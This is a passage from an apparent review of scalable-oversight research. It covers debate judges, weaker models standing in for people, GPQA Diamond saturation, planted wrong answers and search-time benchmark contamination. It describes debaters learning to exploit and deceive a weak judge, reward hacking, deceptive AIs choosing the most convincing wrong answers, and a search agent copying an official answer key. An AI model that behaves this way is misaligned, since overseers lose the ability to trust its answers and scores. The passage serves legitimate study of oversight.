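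As of 2025, the same authors knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. The experiments on COVID-19 and on scientific developments are not counterexamples, because their consultants were assigned the answers they defended.

### Weaker models as stand-ins for people

Most of the evidence on judges who see everything comes from language models playing the non-expert, because experiments of the same size with people would be far too expensive. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used about five million model calls. The results may not carry over to people, because what a weak model lacks is mostly different from what a person with a search engine lacks.

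Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same statements as people. Before the debate, people scored about 48%, close to guessing, while models that received no special instructions averaged about 80%, and the stronger ones scored between 85% and 93%. The models had evidently seen most of the facts in training, so debate could not inform them as it had informed people, and its effects were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not quite a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

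The researchers tried to make the models more like uninformed people by instructing them to hold a false belief, such as that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft. People who really held such beliefs improved from 20% to 44% after a single debate, while Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold them, went from 13% to 8%. The researchers also told the model to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons, so it had to balance this against holding the belief. A model acting ignorant still has the knowledge it is pretending to lack, and there is no reason to expect a debate to affect it the way it affects people who really lack that knowledge.

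Rahman and colleagues went furthest in imitating people. They gave model judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of particular kinds of person. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a persona. The team sees this as a sign that such models could help supervise advanced AI. That may be so, but the higher score counts against using them as substitutes for people in an experiment, because substitutes should make the mistakes that people make. The models without a persona scored within half a point of people, but they could have failed on different claims, so they may not be good substitutes either.

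Model and human judges are harder to compare on reasoning. The model that failed to judge the logic puzzles correctly had every premise, and a debater pointed out the flaw. An educated person who took time over each step might well have seen it, though nobody seems to have given people the same debates. Models also judge in ways that people don't. Kenton and colleagues found that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and they speculate that models prefer arguments from models in their own family. A person would have no such preference, but might be swayed by an answer they had seen first.

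Results can also depend heavily on which model is the judge. Elasky and colleagues reused the debates and consultancies on programming problems, replacing only the judge with a larger model from the same family. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better after consultancies but no better after debates. A researcher who began with the larger judge would have concluded that debate hardly matters, and we can't tell from either judge which conclusion holds for a person who has never written a program.

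Using a weak model in place of human judges could mislead researchers in either direction. It may make debate look less useful than it is for people who lack facts, because the model already has them. It may also make debate look more useful than it is on technical material, because a small model can trace a counterexample through a program, which most laypeople cannot do. A researcher could check for these errors by giving a few hundred of the same debates to people with web access and to several candidate models, and checking whether they fail on the same questions, since their average scores could match even if they don't.

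The choice of judge matters more once developers train debaters on its verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe two training experiments from 2026 with encouraging results. Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker model judge, and accuracy on mathematical problems rose. A second paper by Kenton's group found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted. But in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters will adapt to their judge's weaknesses, so training against a small model prepares them to deceive small models, and testing them with that same judge would not show how they would fare with a person.

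## Google-proof questions now that AI can answer them

The best AI models now answer nearly every question in GPQA Diamond correctly. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. The highest score in Vals AI's tests is 95.45%, for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specialists who validated the full GPQA question set chose the writer's answer only 65% of the time.

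Evaluators have largely stopped using GPQA to compare new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" in May. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its overall index of model ability for the same reason. Vals AI has archived its results and no longer runs the test on new models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to distinguish and close to the highest score anyone expects. On GPQA Diamond, for example, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by two questions. But an oversight experiment doesn't need to rank models. It needs mistakes for overseers to catch, and a test on which the five best models all scored 60% would provide plenty even though it couldn't rank them. GPQA Diamond no longer suits these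 experiments well because the best models make hardly any mistakes on it.

### Seven errors, some of which may be correct answers

A score of 96.3% on 198 questions means about seven answers were marked wrong. Some of those may be correct, with the error in the answer key.

The most direct estimate of faulty questions comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*. They had 20 specialists, 17 of them with PhDs, review a solution to each of the 198 questions. The team marked seven questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question's writer. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt. The specialists could be mistaken about some of the seven. They may also have missed some faults, because they read solutions based on the writer's explanation instead of solving the questions from scratch. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks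 with Item Response Theory* flagged questions at almost the same rate.

A model that solved every sound question and disagreed with seven wrong answer keys would score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%. That is almost exactly GPT-6 Astra's score, so Astra may have made no real errors. But the published score doesn't show which questions it missed. If it missed seven sound questions and matched all seven wrong keys, it made 14 real errors.

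Even seven real errors would be too few for an experiment. If overseers caught three of them, the catch rate would be 43%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 82%. Adding overseers would improve the estimate for those seven questions, but not for the model's errors in general.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either, because an overseer who approves every answer scores 96.3%. One who catches all seven errors but wrongly rejects 4% of the 191 right answers makes about eight mistakes and scores slightly lower.

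At this error rate, collecting 100 errors would take about 2,700 questions. GPQA cost roughly $270 per question, so 2,700 questions would cost over $700,000. If the new questions were as reliable as GPQA Diamond's, about 95 of them would also have doubtful answer keys, nearly as many as the errors the researchers wanted to study.

### Using a weaker model

Experimenters can get more errors by using a weaker model. Vals AI's results include many that still make plenty of mistakes.

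| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Wrong answers out of 198 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 85.9% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 79.5% | 41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 84.3% | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 65.2% | 69 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 53.8% | 92 |

Faulty answer keys matter much less for GPT-4o, since seven of them could explain at most 8% of its wrong answers. GPT-4o also fits the sandwiching design, because its score lies between the non-experts' 34% and the specialists' 65%, although those two figures are for the full question set. GPT-6 Astra scores well above both groups.

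The drawback of having overseers practise on a 2024 model's mistakes is that its errors may be cruder than a current model's and its explanations less persuasive, so people who catch them might still miss a stronger model's errors. Turning off a newer model's reasoning is a compromise, because the model keeps its knowledge but makes more mistakes. These may differ from the mistakes it makes when it reasons at length, which is how people would use it for hard questions.

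### Planting wrong answers

The alternative is to write wrong answers on purpose, as Recchia and colleagues did for GPQA Diamond. For each question, a version of GPT-4 drafted a solution arguing for a wrong answer, and specialists then tried to make the errors harder to spot. They were told to fool people outside the field, even those who had time to check formulas and definitions online. The specialists modified 165 of the 198 drafts.

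This method can produce as many errors as researchers want. It also records the first wrong step in each solution, so they can check whether an overseer who rejects a solution has found the real flaw. Recchia and colleagues point out that most oversight studies score only the verdict. An overseer who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets full marks in such a study, but will probably do worse on the next question.

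Planted errors take specialists' time, and they may not resemble the errors a model would make. In 19 cases the team changed the answer options, usually because the specialists couldn't argue convincingly enough for any of the original wrong answers. The changes make the set more deceptive, but they also replace some of the mistakes a model could have made on the original question. Overseers may also find planted errors easier to catch, as the judges in Kenton's experiment did with assigned wrong answers.

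Planting errors also changes how often the AI is wrong. An overseer who sees a wrong answer half the time has reason to be suspicious, while someone using a model that is right 96% of the time may stop checking. Experimenters could keep the error rate realistic by planting one error in every 25 answers. But if each answer took 20 minutes to research, an overseer would need more than eight hours for every planted error.

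The choice between the two methods depends on the experiment's purpose. A weaker model's errors are a reasonable stand-in for honest mistakes. Planted errors are closer to what a deceptive AI would do, since it could choose the question and wrong answer that best suited it. Honest mistakes become rarer as models improve, so deception becomes a larger part of what overseers must guard against. However, a model that can answer 96% of the questions can probably also write more convincing false solutions than GPT-4 could. Experimenters could combine the methods by collecting a weaker model's wrong answers and having a current model argue for them.

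### Search engines that answer the question

GPQA's non-experts scored 34% with web access, but the web has changed since they took the test. A search engine may now show an AI-written answer above its results, and chatbots are easy to reach. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4% and took about 20 seconds per question. At its listed prices, an answer costs around three cents. A non-expert who copied those answers would score well above the specialists without understanding the questions.

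Researchers who want to know what people can do without AI must therefore keep it out of the search results, as Zhang and colleagues did in their trial with biology novices. In that trial, a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early but continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions. They asked participants not to look at the answers but had no sure way of enforcing this.

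Studies of AI search agents give a better idea of how often this happens, because the software records every page an agent retrieves. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents made by Perplexity and counted how often they retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. The agents did so on about 3.4% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam and in 1.9% to 4.2% of attempts at GPQA questions. In one recorded case, an agent worked out its own answer, found the official one and used that instead.

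Some of those questions might have been easy anyway, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Their counts covered only one website, so the real rate of leaks may be higher. But agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from that site, perhaps because their search tools could not read its previews.

The leaks made little difference to the agents' overall GPQA scores, which stayed about the same whether the agents could search freely, use only pages from before the test's release, or not search at all. Han and colleagues conclude that the models could answer most of the questions without the web. Non-experts have more to gain from a leak, but finding the answers to 4% of the questions would raise their average only from 34% to about 37%.

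Older and more widely copied questions are much easier to find. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied medical exam questions, which often reappear on revision websites and forums. An agent called Tongyi Deep Research found pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one set, MedMCQA, but to fewer than 3% of those in another, MedQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research, however, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. So whether a question is Google-proof can depend on who or what is searching, and when.

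A researcher could approximate the web of 2023 by showing participants only pages from before GPQA's release. Han and colleagues used such a date filter, though it can let through undated pages. A saved copy of the web would be more reliable. Either approach brings back the artificial restrictions that Google-proof questions were supposed to make unnecessary.

Experimenters could instead let the overseers consult any AI they like. Checking one company's model against another's is a sensible precaution, and this could measure how well it works. But the result would depend largely on whether the two models make the same mistakes, and would show little about human judgement. The method would also be least useful when no other model was as capable as the one being supervised.

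### What newer questions give up

Epoch AI lists four features of the classic reasoning test: the questions are text-only, the answers are easy to grade, the tasks take at most several hours, and human experts do better than AI. It argues that new tests have to drop at least one of these. An oversight experiment requires that someone knows the answer, that the overseer can't find it without the AI, and that the model is sometimes wrong. Most newer tests meet the third condition by weakening one of the other two.

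Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* describes as designed to be "Google-proof", but some of the answers are now online. Its successor, HLE-Diamond, is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm now uses this version in its index and treats the original as a legacy test. Separating reasoning from knowledge questions could help in studying what non-experts lack, since a fact sheet ought to help them more on the knowledge questions. But this is only a starting point, because a question that tests a specialist's knowledge may also require reasoning that an outsider can't do.

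CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, does better on the second condition because its solutions are private. Its second version has 70 problems, and seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis uses only the remaining 40 in its index. This keeps the test difficult but makes the first condition harder to meet. A correct solution to a problem with a faulty answer key counts as wrong, so nearly all the faulty problems will be among the 40. If three of the original 70 were faulty, their share would rise from 4% to 7.5%. Overseers would then more often face cases in which the AI was right and the key was wrong.

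The first condition is already hard to meet in research-level mathematics. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the four main levels of its FrontierMath test. Models' scores rose afterwards, so some of their apparent mistakes were due to errors in the test. By comparison, the review of GPQA Diamond cast doubt on only 3.5% of the questions.

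Another Epoch AI collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, does not meet the first condition in its usual form. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. Experimenters can still use the program to score the overseers, as long as the overseers don't have it. But there is no specialist who could supervise the AI properly and show how much better the non-experts could have done. The problems are also unusual as tests of oversight, because a real overseer could run the program instead of judging the argument.

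Tests that combine text with images often fail the second condition. Epoch AI's staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to identify the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%, while informal trials suggested people could do the task in well under half an hour. Such tasks reveal a weakness in the models, but overseers don't need an oversight method for work they can do unaided.

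Very long tasks, such as software projects that would take a person weeks, leave even a skilled overseer short of time, which is the older version of the scalable oversight problem. Tasks without a definite right answer weaken the first condition, because experts have to judge each result. This can work where experts already agree on how to mark. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Where experts disagree about quality, experimenters can't easily tell whether an overseer was right.

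### Expert writing and secret answers

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 tests to find out what keeps a test useful for longer, and found high saturation in 29. Tests that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, while tests with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones. But only four tests had secret questions, which is too few to rule out a benefit from secrecy. The expert-made tests also tended to be newer than the crowdsourced ones, so age may explain part of their advantage.

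Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Older tests were more saturated and larger ones less so, but the effect of size is partly built into the measure. The saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the margin of statistical error (the standard error) for that gap. Adding questions reduces the error, which raises R and lowers S, even if the models' scores stay the same.

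Vals AI's top five scores on GPQA Diamond range from 93.94% to 95.45%. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index replaces the number of questions with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating, so it treats these 198 questions as about 14. The standard error is then about 8.4 points. Dividing the 1.51-point range by that error gives an R of 0.18 and a saturation score, S, of 0.97, which they class as very high. Using all 198 questions reduces the error to about 2.3 points and S to 0.64, which is only moderate saturation.

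Their results suggest that spending on expert question writers does more to keep a test difficult than spending on hiding the questions. Artificial Analysis still doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40% in September 2026, to make it harder for developers to game the scores. Oversight researchers have a different reason to keep answers secret, since overseers could otherwise look them up. But an AI in the search results can still work out an answer that was never published.
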